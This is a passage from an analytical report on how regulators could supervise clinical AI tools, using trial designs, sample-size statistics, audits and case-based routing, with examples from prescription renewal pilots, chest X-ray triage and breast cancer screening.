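Clinicians also differ in how often they miss dangerous conditions. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), four physicians worked through records of real emergency visits for chest pain. Two missed a dangerous condition in about 26% of the cases where a miss was possible, and a third missed half. The best AI agent missed 22.4%. Each physician saw different patients, so some of these differences may come from how hard the cases were. On the cases of a physician who missed 26.1%, one AI agent missed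 43.5%. A maker could therefore make the same tool look safe or unsafe by choosing which physician to compare it with.

Deference, by contrast, raises the agreement rate without the tool getting any better. A clinician who sees the tool's answer first may accept it because of automation bias or to save time. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) gives an idea of how much a tool can influence clinicians. Patients talked to AMIE before an urgent-care visit, and clinicians later rated its effect. In 25 of 44 ratings, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in the consultation.

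A plain agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. The rate falls by the same amount whether a tool wrongly renews a blood thinner for someone with a stomach bleed or gives 90 days of an allergy tablet when the physician prefers 30. Zabolotnii and colleagues warn that a system can have acceptable average quality and still be dangerous if its worst errors fall in high-risk cases.

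Agreement is still worth recording. Recording it takes almost no extra work when clinicians are already reviewing every case, a low agreement rate gives an early warning, and each disagreement is a case to investigate. Hayat and colleagues chose agreement because in medicine there is often no certain right answer to use instead.

Regulators could learn much more from the same reviews if, in a random share of cases, the clinician decided before seeing the tool's answer. Where the two differed, a panel could judge both decisions and grade the harm each might do, without knowing which was the tool's. The decisions would need a standard format to hide their origin. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* similarly graded only the physicians' lists of diagnoses, so that their writing style wouldn't affect the result.

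### Silent running

In silent running, which FDA's discussion paper calls shadow deployment, clinicians can't defer to the tool because nobody treating the patient sees its answer. Researchers later compare the tool's decisions with the clinicians' and with what happened to the patient. The test includes missing records, badly written notes and the site's real mix of patients, but the tool's mistakes harm nobody. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) lists silent running among the steps needed for stronger evidence, along with tests at independent institutions and separate results for different groups of patients.

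The main limit of a silent trial is that patients are treated according to the clinician's decision. If the tool would have renewed a drug and the clinician stopped it, nobody finds out whether renewing it would have done harm. Experts have to judge these disagreements, which are the cases that matter most. A tool that interviews patients also can't be entirely silent, since patients have to talk to it.

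Microsoft plans a study of roughly this kind at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes reports that patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians evaluate them independently, and that the company has given no start date. If the physicians don't see the AI's assessment, the study will avoid the main flaw in Doctronic's study.

### The IDx-DR trial

A prospective accuracy trial compares the tool with an independent standard that researchers choose in advance. The trial that supported the FDA's 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR, a program for diabetic eye disease, is a good model. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that made the program, and colleagues published the results in npj Digital Medicine that year. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where ordinary clinic staff photographed their eyes. An independent reading centre judged each patient's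 eyes from more extensive images than the program had.

Before seeing any results, the investigators set two targets. The program had to detect more than 85% of patients with disease beyond the mild stage (its sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 82.5% of the others (its specificity). Among the 819 patients with complete results, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%.

Setting the targets in advance matters because a company that sets them afterwards can always choose ones its product has met. The trial also tested the program as the company wanted to sell it, working alone in the kind of clinic that would buy it, with the kind of staff who would run it. Of these features, Doctronic's study had only real patients.

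The results still leave some doubt. A sensitivity of 87.2% means that the program missed about one in eight patients with the disease, and the confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. The trial also didn't follow patients to find out whether fewer lost their sight. This gap is small because doctors already know that treating diabetic eye disease in time saves sight. A panel might rate the evidence high for the program's accuracy and moderate for its effect on patients' vision.

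Prescription renewals are harder to test in this way. No reading centre can say for certain whether a patient should continue a drug, and the correct answer may depend on a blood pressure that nobody has measured. A trial would need to compare the AI's decisions with those of a panel of physicians who had full records and probably a fresh examination of each patient.

### Trials in real care

AI that talks to patients or adjusts their medicines has only begun to reach real clinics. The AMIE study's results cover 98 urgent-care cases. In 44 ratings, clinicians judged the AI conversation somewhat harmful once and never very harmful. This is encouraging for using AI to prepare for a visit. But every patient then saw a clinician who could correct the AI's mistakes, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen without one.

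A randomised trial can compare patient outcomes when the tool acts alone with those under ordinary care. Medical Economics describes one from 2023 in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while patients whose physicians adjusted it took more than 56. This is closer to evidence for unsupervised use than anything from Doctronic, because the AI guided the changes at home between appointments. But the trial had only 32 patients, too few to show how often the AI might cause a dangerous drop in blood sugar.

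Reaching the right dose is also a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, such as avoiding kidney failure or blindness. Surrogates can be misleading. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a trial in a Spanish bowel cancer screening programme. Software helped doctors find more of certain small growths, but they found advanced growths, the ones most likely to matter, in 34.8% of examinations with the software and 34.6% without it.

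For a tool that renews prescriptions, useful outcomes would include emergency visits, serious side effects and days without medicine. A network could randomise patients between AI renewal and the usual route, starting with low-risk drugs. Decisions in the AI group would have to take effect without a physician's approval, because otherwise the trial would not test the AI alone. A fair objection is that this exposes patients to the risk being studied. Running the tool silently first and setting hard stops would reduce that risk, and patients would have to consent. A trial of a few thousand people could still miss a harm that affects one in 10,000.

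### Other patients, sites and versions

A good result at one hospital may not hold at others. Baydili and colleagues describe two trials of AI assistance in stomach examinations. A randomised trial at one centre found that the AI cut the share of tumours and precancerous growths that doctors missed from 27.3% to 6.1%. A later trial with 29,514 people at 24 hospitals found such growths in 1.42% of patients with the AI and 1.25% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The trials measured different things, but only the single-centre trial showed a clear benefit. Tumours are rarer in ordinary practice, and doctors and working habits differ between hospitals.

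Results may also differ between groups of patients. Doctronic's 500 visits were all by telehealth, in the United States and in English, so they provide little evidence about the multilingual service that Utah now offers. An overall average can hide poor results in a small group, such as people with kidney disease, who are also among the most likely to be harmed by a wrong renewal.

Even the same patient can describe a problem in different ways. Wu and colleagues had physicians change details in the test cases that should not have affected the advice, and every model they tested did worse on the altered cases. A tool that passes tests on neatly written files may therefore do worse with a rambling answer from a worried patient.

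Another difficulty is that AI models can be replaced before studies of them are published. Three of the 2026 studies that *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o or o1, which newer models had already replaced by the time the results appeared. The newer models are probably better on average, but they may make different dangerous errors.

Repeating a whole trial for each update would be impractical. For decisions based on a fixed file, a maker could run the new version on stored cases and have clinicians examine every case in which its decision changed. Conversations are harder to replay because, if the new version asks a different question, nobody knows what the patient would have replied. An updated conversational system would therefore need at least a short period of supervised or silent use on new cases.

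### From evidence to supervision

The grid below combines the grade of evidence with the severity of a wrong decision. It is an illustration, and no regulator uses it. The grade in the first column is for evidence that the tool is safe when it acts alone.

| Certainty and typical evidence | Minor harm, easily reversed | Serious harm, usually correctable within days | Severe or irreversible harm |
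|---|---|---|---|
| Very low: examinations, simulated cases, agreement by clinicians who saw the tool's answer | Pre-release review | Pre-release review | Silent running only |
| Low: agreement with clinicians who decided independently | Retrospective review | Pre-release review | Pre-release review |
| Moderate: silent running or an accuracy trial at similar sites | Sampled audit | Retrospective review | Pre-release review |
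| High: randomised trial of the tool alone, with patient outcomes | Escalation, with occasional audits | Sampled audit | Retrospective review |

Each cell applies only if the results were good and came from enough cases. A tool should not move down the table if a high-quality trial of it found extra deaths. The bottom right cell is the most debatable, because a later review cannot undo an irreversible error. Morrell and colleagues would require a physician's prior approval there whatever the evidence.

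Doctronic's first-phase results belong in the top row of the grid because its physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations rather than making their own decisions first. Every drug on its list would therefore stay under pre-release review for now. If physicians decided independently on a sample of cases and the results were still good, vitamins and allergy tablets could move to retrospective review, while apixaban would remain under pre-release review.

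The grid is stricter than FDA was with IDx-DR. Because the evidence is moderate and a mistake can leave disease untreated for a year, an eye doctor would have to review every result afterwards under the grid, which FDA did not require. FDA's choice is easier to defend if many of the patients would otherwise have had no eye examination. The grid doesn't compare the device with the care patients would otherwise get, so a regulator using such a grid would have to add that comparison.

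## How many supervised cases are enough?

The grid above works only if each result comes from enough cases, and the number needed depends on how rare an error the regulator wants to rule out. A few hundred supervised cases can expose a tool that often makes mistakes, but they are too few to rule out a mistake that would harm one patient in 10,000.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tool makes harmful errors at a true rate p, and each case is independent of the others. The chance of no harmful error in one case is 1 − p, and the chance of none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tool with an error rate of 1% would get through 100 cases cleanly 37% of the time, so a clean record of that length doesn't rule out a rate of 1%. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set the chance of a clean record to 5%:

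(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is an upper 95% confidence bound. If the true rate were any higher, this many cases without an event would occur less than 5% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

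| Cases without a harmful error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The right-hand column gives u from the inequality in the first section. One harmful error in 250 cases would raise u from 1.2% to about 1.9%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the risk that a dangerous system looks safe. A system that does harm once in 1,000 cases would have a 77.9% chance of showing no harm in 250 cases.

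In the invented clinic network, each review takes three minutes, so clinicians could check 250 renewals in 12.5 hours. Checking 30,000 would take 1,500 hours, and the network would need 150 days to receive that many requests.

Some statisticians find the rule too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. If each of nine drug groups has 250 cases with no events, the bound for each is 1.2%, and so is their average. But pooling all 2,250 cases puts the overall rate below about 0.13%, as long as future patients use the drugs in the same proportions.

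*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including what is already known in the estimate. A regulator might count 500 clean cases from a silent trial as equal to supervised ones, which would lower the bound after 250 supervised cases from 1.2% to 0.4%. Giving the silent cases half weight would lower it to 0.6%. Counting the silent trial is better than ignoring it, but the company will want full weight for every favourable study, so the regulator should choose the weights before seeing the supervised results.

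### Cases that count for less than one

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent, but several prescriptions for one patient are not. If the AI has misunderstood a patient's kidney disease, it may get all of that patient's renewals wrong. Kaur describes a standard correction, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of cases per patient and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar one patient's results are. If 125 people each renew two prescriptions and ρ is 0.5, the 250 prescriptions count as about 167 independent cases, and the bound rises from 1.2% to 1.8%. The same correction applies to Doctronic's gates, which count prescriptions.

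The supervised cases must also resemble later ones. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of AI that answers questions about medical images, warns that its statistical guarantees do not hold if the questions change between testing and use. Even without such a change, the general-purpose models in the study almost never qualified for a guarantee when the permitted error rate was 10%, and never did when it was 5%.

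### Tools that pass by luck

A gate of 95% agreement will let through some tools whose true agreement is lower. Take a tool whose decisions physicians would accept 93% of the time in the long run. On 100 cases the gate allows five disagreements, and the binomial formula gives the chance of five or fewer:

P(pass) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.07ᵏ × 0.93¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 5

The answer is 29%. On 250 cases the gate allows 12 disagreements, and the same calculation gives 10%.

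A regulator can reduce this risk by applying the gate to the lower confidence bound on agreement rather than to the observed rate. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for a diagnostic AI, letting it work without review only if the lower bound on its accuracy is at least 95%. Among patients with acute abdominal pain, the AI was right in 96.67% of the half of cases where its evidence looked strongest. The confidence interval ran from 93.97% to 98.18%, however, so the true figure could be below 95%. Running each consultation five times and taking the consensus raised accuracy to 99%, with a lower bound above 97%.

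Requiring a lower bound of 95% allows six disagreements in 250 cases instead of 12. The table gives the chance that tools of different quality would pass.

| True agreement | At least 95% observed, 100 cases | At least 95% observed, 250 cases | Lower bound at least 95%, 250 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 29% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 96% | 79% | 80% | 13% |
| 98% | 98% | 99.8% | 76% |

The stricter gate almost never passes the 93% tool, but it also fails most 96% tools, which should pass. Only more cases can reduce both mistakes at once. Legion Health's two gates do this in part. A tool with 97% true agreement has a 13% chance of passing the first gate, which requires more than 98% agreement on 250 requests, and almost no chance of passing the second, which requires more than 99% on the next 1,000. But a 97% tool that passed the first gate would renew up to 1,000 prescriptions without a physician's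 prior approval before it failed the second.

### Showing that a tool is no worse than a clinician

A regulator may care less about a fixed percentage than about whether patients do worse than under ordinary care. A non-inferiority trial tests this. No trial can prove that two error rates are identical, so the investigators decide in advance the largest increase they would tolerate, called the margin. The tool passes only if the upper confidence bound on the increase is below the margin.

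Suppose clinicians make a harmful error in 2% of renewals and the margin is one percentage point. If the tool is equally safe, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the error rate of 0.02 and m is the margin of 0.01. The two constants give an equally safe tool an 80% chance of passing and a tool exactly one point worse a 5% chance. The result is about 2,400 patients per group. Halving the margin quadruples the number, to about 9,700.

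A small trial that finds "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence. With 100 patients and two harmful errors in each group, the tool could still be about three percentage points worse than the clinicians.

The margin is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. A margin of one percentage point would allow 1,000 extra harmful errors over 100,000 renewals. That could be defensible if many patients would otherwise run out of medicine, but the investigators should have to show it. They should also compare each new version with clinicians rather than with the previous version, because otherwise five versions in a row could each be slightly worse than the last and still pass.

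### Checking the results early

Regulators have good reason to look at results as they come in, but each extra attempt gives a weak tool another chance to pass. If the 93% tool may attempt the 100-case gate three times, with new cases each time, its chance of passing at least once rises from 29% to 64%. Regulators can counter this by dividing the permitted risk of wrongly passing a tool between the attempts. Under the formula that Qiu and colleagues use, a tool with a perfect record passes a 95% gate after 52 cases. If the regulator splits the 5% risk evenly over two attempts, the tool needs 73 cases.

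Sequential testing allows a check after every case without this problem. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the basic method in the 1940s. The regulator sets a good rate and a bad rate, here 97% and 93% agreement, and tracks which explains the results better. Each agreement multiplies the odds in favour of the good rate by 0.97/0.93, or 1.043. Each disagreement multiplies them by 0.03/0.07, or 0.43. The tool passes when the odds reach 19 to 1 in favour and fails when they reach 19 to 1 against.

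The tool passes if it starts with 70 agreements in a row, and each disagreement adds about 20 to the number of agreements it needs. It would fail if four of the first 14 cases were disagreements. The test would take about 170 cases on average for a tool with a 97% agreement rate and about 130 for one with a 93% rate. A fixed-length test with the same error risks would take about 300.

Researchers already stop unpromising tests early. In *Large Language Models Perform at Chance Level*, four general-purpose models had to distinguish bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and healthy lungs on children's chest X-rays. The researchers had 5,856 images available but stopped after 44, when the results met their rule for giving up. Stopping early for success is riskier, because the first 70 patients might all have simple cases. Requiring a minimum number of cases for each important drug and patient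 group would guard against that.

### Counting dangerous errors separately

Agreement rates don't measure how dangerous an error is, so a regulator could weight errors by severity, as Wu and colleagues did when they scored models' advice. If a minor error counts as 1 and a severe one as 100, a tool that makes 30 minor errors in 1,000 cases scores 30. A tool that makes seven minor errors and three severe ones in 1,000 cases scores 307, although it makes a third as many errors.

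Weighting errors by severity makes the score less certain, because it then depends heavily on a few rare events. After 250 cases without a severe error, the true rate of severe errors could still be as high as 1.2%. If each severe error counts as 100 minor ones, that rate is equivalent to 1.2 minor errors per case, probably far more than the reviewers counted. A separate limit for severe errors is therefore clearer than a single weighted score, but it needs its own, larger number of cases.

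Utah's rule against missed hard stops in its newer pilots is a separate limit of this kind, but only patients to whom a hard stop applies can test it. If one patient in 20 is pregnant or meets another exclusion, 300 cases include about 15 such patients. Even if the AI catches all 15, it could still miss up to 18% of such patients in the long run. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy could fix this by requiring a minimum number of cases in which the AI should have stopped.

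Drug groups raise the same difficulty. If apixaban and rivaroxaban make up a fifth of the 250 prescriptions in their group, only 50 involve either drug. Even if none of those 50 contains an error, the upper bound on the error rate for the two drugs is nearly 6%. If a tenth of patients have kidney disease, only 25 of the 250 cases involve such patients, and the upper bound for them is about 11%, again assuming no errors.

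Separate gates for every subgroup would be impractical. A good tool with a 5% chance of failing each of 20 gates by bad luck would have a 64% chance of failing at least one. It makes more sense to choose in advance a few groups with a medical reason to expect more danger, and to keep their cases under pre-release review until each group has enough of its own.

### What a sampled audit misses

Once clinicians check only a sample, they can miss rare errors entirely. If 1,000 decisions contain five harmful errors, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes none of them is

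(900/1,000) × (899/999) × (898/998) × (897/997) × (896/996) = 59%

A 5% sample has a 77% chance of missing all five. For a 95% chance of including at least one, clinicians would have to read about 450 of the 1,000 files.

A 10% audit is more likely to catch harmful errors if it is repeated. If the tool makes five harmful errors every month, six monthly audits have a 4% chance of missing all of them, though by then about 30 patients will have been exposed to a harmful error.

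The number of files audited matters more than the percentage. A clinic with 400 renewals a month that audits 5% reads 20 files, and has about a 90% chance of missing an error that affects one patient in 200. A national service that audits 5% of 100,000 renewals reads 5,000 files and would almost certainly find it. Utah's later stages set only percentages, and a minimum number of files each month would protect patients better while the pilots are small.

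### Reviewers who miss errors

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every harmful error. If they catch only half, 250 cases in which they found no harmful errors support an upper bound of 2.4% on the harmful error rate, rather than 1.2%. A 10% audit by these reviewers is about as effective as a 5% audit by perfect reviewers, and has a 77% chance of finding none of the five errors.

Missed errors also bias non-inferiority trials in the tool's favour. If the tool errs in 3% of cases and clinicians in 2%, the difference is one percentage point. Reviewers who catch half of the errors in both groups will find 1.5% and 1%, so the difference shrinks to half a point and the tool's error rate looks closer to the clinicians' than it is.

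A regulator can estimate how much reviewers miss by planting cases with known errors among the real ones. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, they find about 70% of errors of that kind, though 20 cases give only a rough figure. The regulator can also have two people review the same cases independently. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so her 10 are probably about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain undiscovered.

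Comparing two reviewers works only if they miss errors for unrelated reasons. If both lack the same fact, such as a recent blood pressure reading, they will miss the same errors, and the estimate of total errors will be too low. To find the errors both missed, someone has to examine some of the patients or follow what happens to them.

### Published guidance on sample size

The closest published guidance is for models that predict a patient's risk. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, explain how many patients researchers need to test an existing model on new data. A common rule of thumb is at least 100 patients who had the outcome being predicted and 100 who did not, or 200 of each to check the predicted risks in detail. If the outcome were a harmful renewal and 1% of renewals were harmful, finding 100 harmful ones would take about 10,000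 cases.

Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point, because the right number depends on the model and the setting. They recommend choosing how precise the estimate must be and calculating the sample size from that. In one of their examples, earlier researchers had tested a model of back pain on 53 people. Based on that test, the model could have explained anywhere from 20% to 60% of the variation in pain. A precise estimate would have required 886 people.

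Their formulas would need adapting for a tool that acts, but regulators could adopt the principle directly. Utah's agreements state how many cases must be supervised but not what error rate that number should rule out. More guidance should come from a project led by Riley on how much data developers need to keep models accurate and fair when they update them. The University of Birmingham's page for *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* lists the project as due to end in April 2027.

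### Fewer cases for low-harm tasks

In its proposal, published by the Utah Department of Commerce, Doctronic argues that a routine refill is a lower-risk encounter and so deserves lighter scrutiny. For many drugs, this is a good reply to demands for thousands of supervised cases, because under the first section's inequality, u × h ≤ t, a smaller h allows a larger u. If a minor mistake counts as 1 unit of harm and the regulator will accept an average of 0.02 units per renewal, u can be as high as 0.02.

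| Harm of one mistake | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, such as a needless allergy tablet | 2% | 150 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| 100, such as a serious bleed | 0.02% | 15,000 |

On these invented figures, Utah's 250 cases are more than enough for allergy tablets and far too few for apixaban. The state's office promises in its FAQ that the evidence it requires "rises with the risk", but Doctronic's agreement sets the same 250 cases for every medicine group.

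Kaur reaches a similar conclusion by considering the consequences of a wrong decision. Suppose a regulator thinks a system is equally likely to do harm once in 1,000 cases or once in 2,000. If wrongly releasing the worse system would be twice as bad as needlessly delaying the better one, 1,386 cases without harm are enough to justify release. If it would be 100 times as bad, the regulator needs 9,204.

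Lighter supervision also produces evidence. Unless a single dose could do irreversible harm, a regulator could permit retrospective review after a few hundred clean cases. It could then wait for a few thousand before moving to a sampled audit, because h is higher under a sampled audit than under retrospective review.

For rare, severe dangers, deliberate tests can replace some of the waiting for real cases. If a dangerous drug combination appears in one of 2,000 requests, there is an 88% chance that 250 ordinary renewals will include no example of it. Testers could instead present the combination in 300 varied simulated conversations. If the tool caught it every time, it would probably miss fewer than 1% of such cases, or less than one in 200,000 requests overall. This result would apply only to the combinations tested, and only to real patients who describe their medicines much as the simulated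 ones did.

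## Could supervision depend on the case as well as the tool?

A tool that is safe for most patients may be dangerous for a few. If every case gets the same supervision, clinicians either spend hours on easy cases or miss the hard ones. Under selective autonomy, the tool acts alone only on cases that meet set conditions and passes the rest to a clinician. The usual condition is a minimum confidence, which is the tool's estimate of the probability that its answer is right.

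### Coverage and selective risk

A case is released if the tool's decision takes effect without a clinician's approval. Coverage is the share of cases that the tool handles alone, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

coverage = released cases / all cases

selective risk = errors among released cases / released cases

Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both. Suppose the invented clinic network runs its renewal tool silently on 1,000 requests, and experts judge every decision. The last column gives the upper 95% bound from the previous section.

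| Minimum confidence | Cases released | Errors among them | Selective risk | Highest plausible risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 4% |
| 80% | 800 | 12 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 98% | 250 | 0 | 0% | 1.2% |

With a threshold of 90%, clinicians would read 80 of the day's 200 requests instead of all of them. That would take four hours rather than ten, if those 80 took no longer than average.

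Raising the threshold from 90% to 98% removes every observed error but barely improves the bound, because only 250 cases remain to calculate it from. The bound on selective risk is the value to use for u in the first section's inequality, so a regulator should count released cases rather than all supervised ones. The network should also confirm its chosen threshold on new cases, because if it tries many thresholds on the same 1,000 requests and keeps the best, part of the result will be luck.

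### Chest X-rays that no radiologist would read

Many chest X-rays are normal, and hospitals could save time if software reported some of them alone. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of this approach at five NHS hospital sites. Over 12 months, a commercial AI classified 12,422 of 63,083 adult X-rays as normal. Experts reviewed cases in which the AI and the radiologist's report disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant abnormalities that the AI had missed.

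If the hospitals had released those 12,422 films, the results would have been:

coverage = 12,422 / 63,083 = 19.7%

selective risk = 31 / 12,422 = 0.25%, or one in 400

Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05% by dividing the 31 misses by all 63,083 films, including 50,661 that a radiologist would still have read. For a patient whose film nobody reads, the risk of a miss is about 0.25%, five times the published figure, with an upper 95% bound of about 0.34%.

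The result also depends on what counts as an error. Of the films that the AI called normal, about 6%, or roughly 750, had radiologists' reports labelled abnormal. The researchers excluded 412 cases in which software had mislabelled the report, and experts considered only 31 of the rest clinically significant. That count leaves out anything that both the AI and the radiologist missed. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal film. An old scar might matter in a young patient but not in someone with chronic lung disease. They want professional bodies or regulators to settle the definition before hospitals use such tools.

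Results vary greatly between places. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and tabulated the hits and misses in each, reconstructing most of the counts from published percentages. The figures below come from five of the studies and treat any missed abnormality as an error, however minor.

| Setting | Films | Coverage | Selective risk | Share of abnormal films missed |
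|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening in Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Several sites in India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 0.10% | 33% |
| A hospital in Singapore | 20,944 | 28.6% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Hospitals in Denmark | 1,529 | 8.5% | 7.7% | 0.9% |

The Indian and Danish results show why selective risk is not enough by itself. The Indian AI missed a third of the abnormal films, but only 0.3% of all films were abnormal, so its selective risk was tiny. A program that called every film normal would have had a selective risk of 0.3%. The Danish AI missed fewer than one abnormal film in 100, yet its selective risk was 7.7% because most patients in the sample had something wrong. A gate for releasing cases should therefore limit both the selective risk and the share of abnormal cases missed.

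Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Several of these researchers also ran the Moscow study, the largest under real conditions. Its reconstructed counts include no false alarms among 315,201 normal films, which is hard to believe.

The better argument for releasing some films is that radiologists miss abnormalities too. In the Danish study, the AI detected 99.1% of abnormal films, while radiologists had detected 72.3% in their original reports. In 2024, after a further study, its lead researcher, Louis Plesner, told the Radiological Society of North America that software could report more than 20% of all chest X-rays at his hospitals with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice, but he still wanted a prospective test first.

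British hospitals couldn't yet act on such results because, as Nash and colleagues explain, the UK's rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the final report. But in the EU, a CE mark allows the company Oxipit to sell a tool that reports normal chest X-rays by itself.

### Routing by the patient's circumstances

A normal X-ray doesn't always mean a patient is well. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. An AI given only the image could be highly confident and correct about it, yet the patient could still need a doctor's attention.

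Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, therefore propose routing cases by more than confidence. Each case would take one of three paths. The AI decides alone, a clinician decides without seeing any AI answer, or the clinician decides with the AI's help. Doctors and developers would write the routing rules together, taking account of six things:

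- the type of task
- the patient's history, symptoms and other results
- how much depends on the decision
- the AI's confidence
- the kinds of case the AI tends to get wrong
- the kinds of case people tend to get wrong

One example is COBIx, an AI that examines tissue samples from the large bowel. These samples make up about 10% of pathology laboratories' work, and 30–40% of them are normal. COBIx first rejects blurred slides and tissue from elsewhere in the body. It then classifies each remaining sample as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormality.

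COBIx could issue the report alone if it classified a sample as normal with high confidence and the doctor who looked inside the bowel also saw nothing wrong. If that doctor saw something abnormal, a pathologist would check the sample regardless of COBIx's confidence. A pathologist would also read every abnormal result, because cancer is too serious to leave to the AI. Samples from patients who have had a transplant would go straight to a pathologist, because these patients can develop a rare condition that COBIx has not learned to recognise.

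The second opinion in this scheme comes from information the hospital already has. The examination of the bowel doesn't depend on the tissue slide, so it can expose a mistake that the AI's confidence would not. The same idea would help with prescription renewals, which the network could release only if the patient's answers matched the pharmacy's records.

Jia and colleagues describe a design but report no results from using it. Two of them founded the company Histofy and own shares in it, and a third does occasional work there. They acknowledge, however, that the AI would release mostly cases that pathologists finish quickly, so a 30% cut in cases would save pathologists less than 30% of their time. They also warn that pathologists who rarely see normal samples may begin to find disease where there is none, and that trainees would lose the simple cases from which they normally learn.

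### Breast screening with fewer readers

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, so programmes there can use AI to go from two readers to one before they consider using none.

The strongest evidence is for removing one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomised 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1–9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports 61,248 readings in the AI group, compared with 109,692 in the standard group.

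HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) summarises the trial's final results on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This rate is a more useful measure than agreement with radiologists because it includes cancers that everyone missed at screening. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, and first author Jessie Gommers said the trial does not support replacing health professionals.

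A Spanish study of 31,301 women went further and let AI clear low-risk mammograms without any human reading. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes the results, which Nature Medicine published in March 2026. Two radiologists read the remaining mammograms with the AI's help, and their workload fell by 63.6%. For every 1,000 women, the new method found one more cancer (7.3 rather than 6.3) and called back seven more women for further tests (5.5% rather than 4.8%).

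The higher detection rate doesn't prove that the cleared mammograms were free of cancer. Radiologists may have found extra cancers in the third of mammograms that they read with AI support, and these could outnumber any that the AI missed. To measure the selective risk, researchers have to follow the women whose mammograms nobody read and count the cancers diagnosed later.

Programmes can also choose where to set the AI's threshold. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of using one AI on mammograms from 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. The AI's maker had set four thresholds in advance. In one simulation, the AI replaced the second reader only when its result matched the first reader's decision that a woman needed no more tests. This cut the workload by 37% and missed none of the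 cancers that two human readers had found. In another, at a less sensitive threshold, the AI also replaced the second reader when its result matched the first reader's decision that a woman did need more tests. This cut the workload by 44% but missed one cancer.

One cancer is too few to establish a difference between the two methods. The researchers also assumed in their simulations that the first reader would work just as carefully knowing that the second reader was a machine, and they don't yet have the three years of follow-up needed to count interval cancers.

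A different approach is to replace the second reader with AI for every woman, instead of using AI to decide which cases need more human readers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that both approaches detected about as many cancers as standard reading. Sorting cases by risk reduced recalls by 11%. When AI replaced a reader, the change in recalls ranged from a small fall to a 90% rise, depending partly on what happened when the AI and the human reader disagreed.

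Those disagreements usually go to a further reader, who can also be wrong. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used past mammograms from 50,000 British women. After arbitration, replacing the second reader with AI was no worse than using two human readers, within a margin of 5%. But the arbitrators overruled the AI on some women who later turned out to have cancer.

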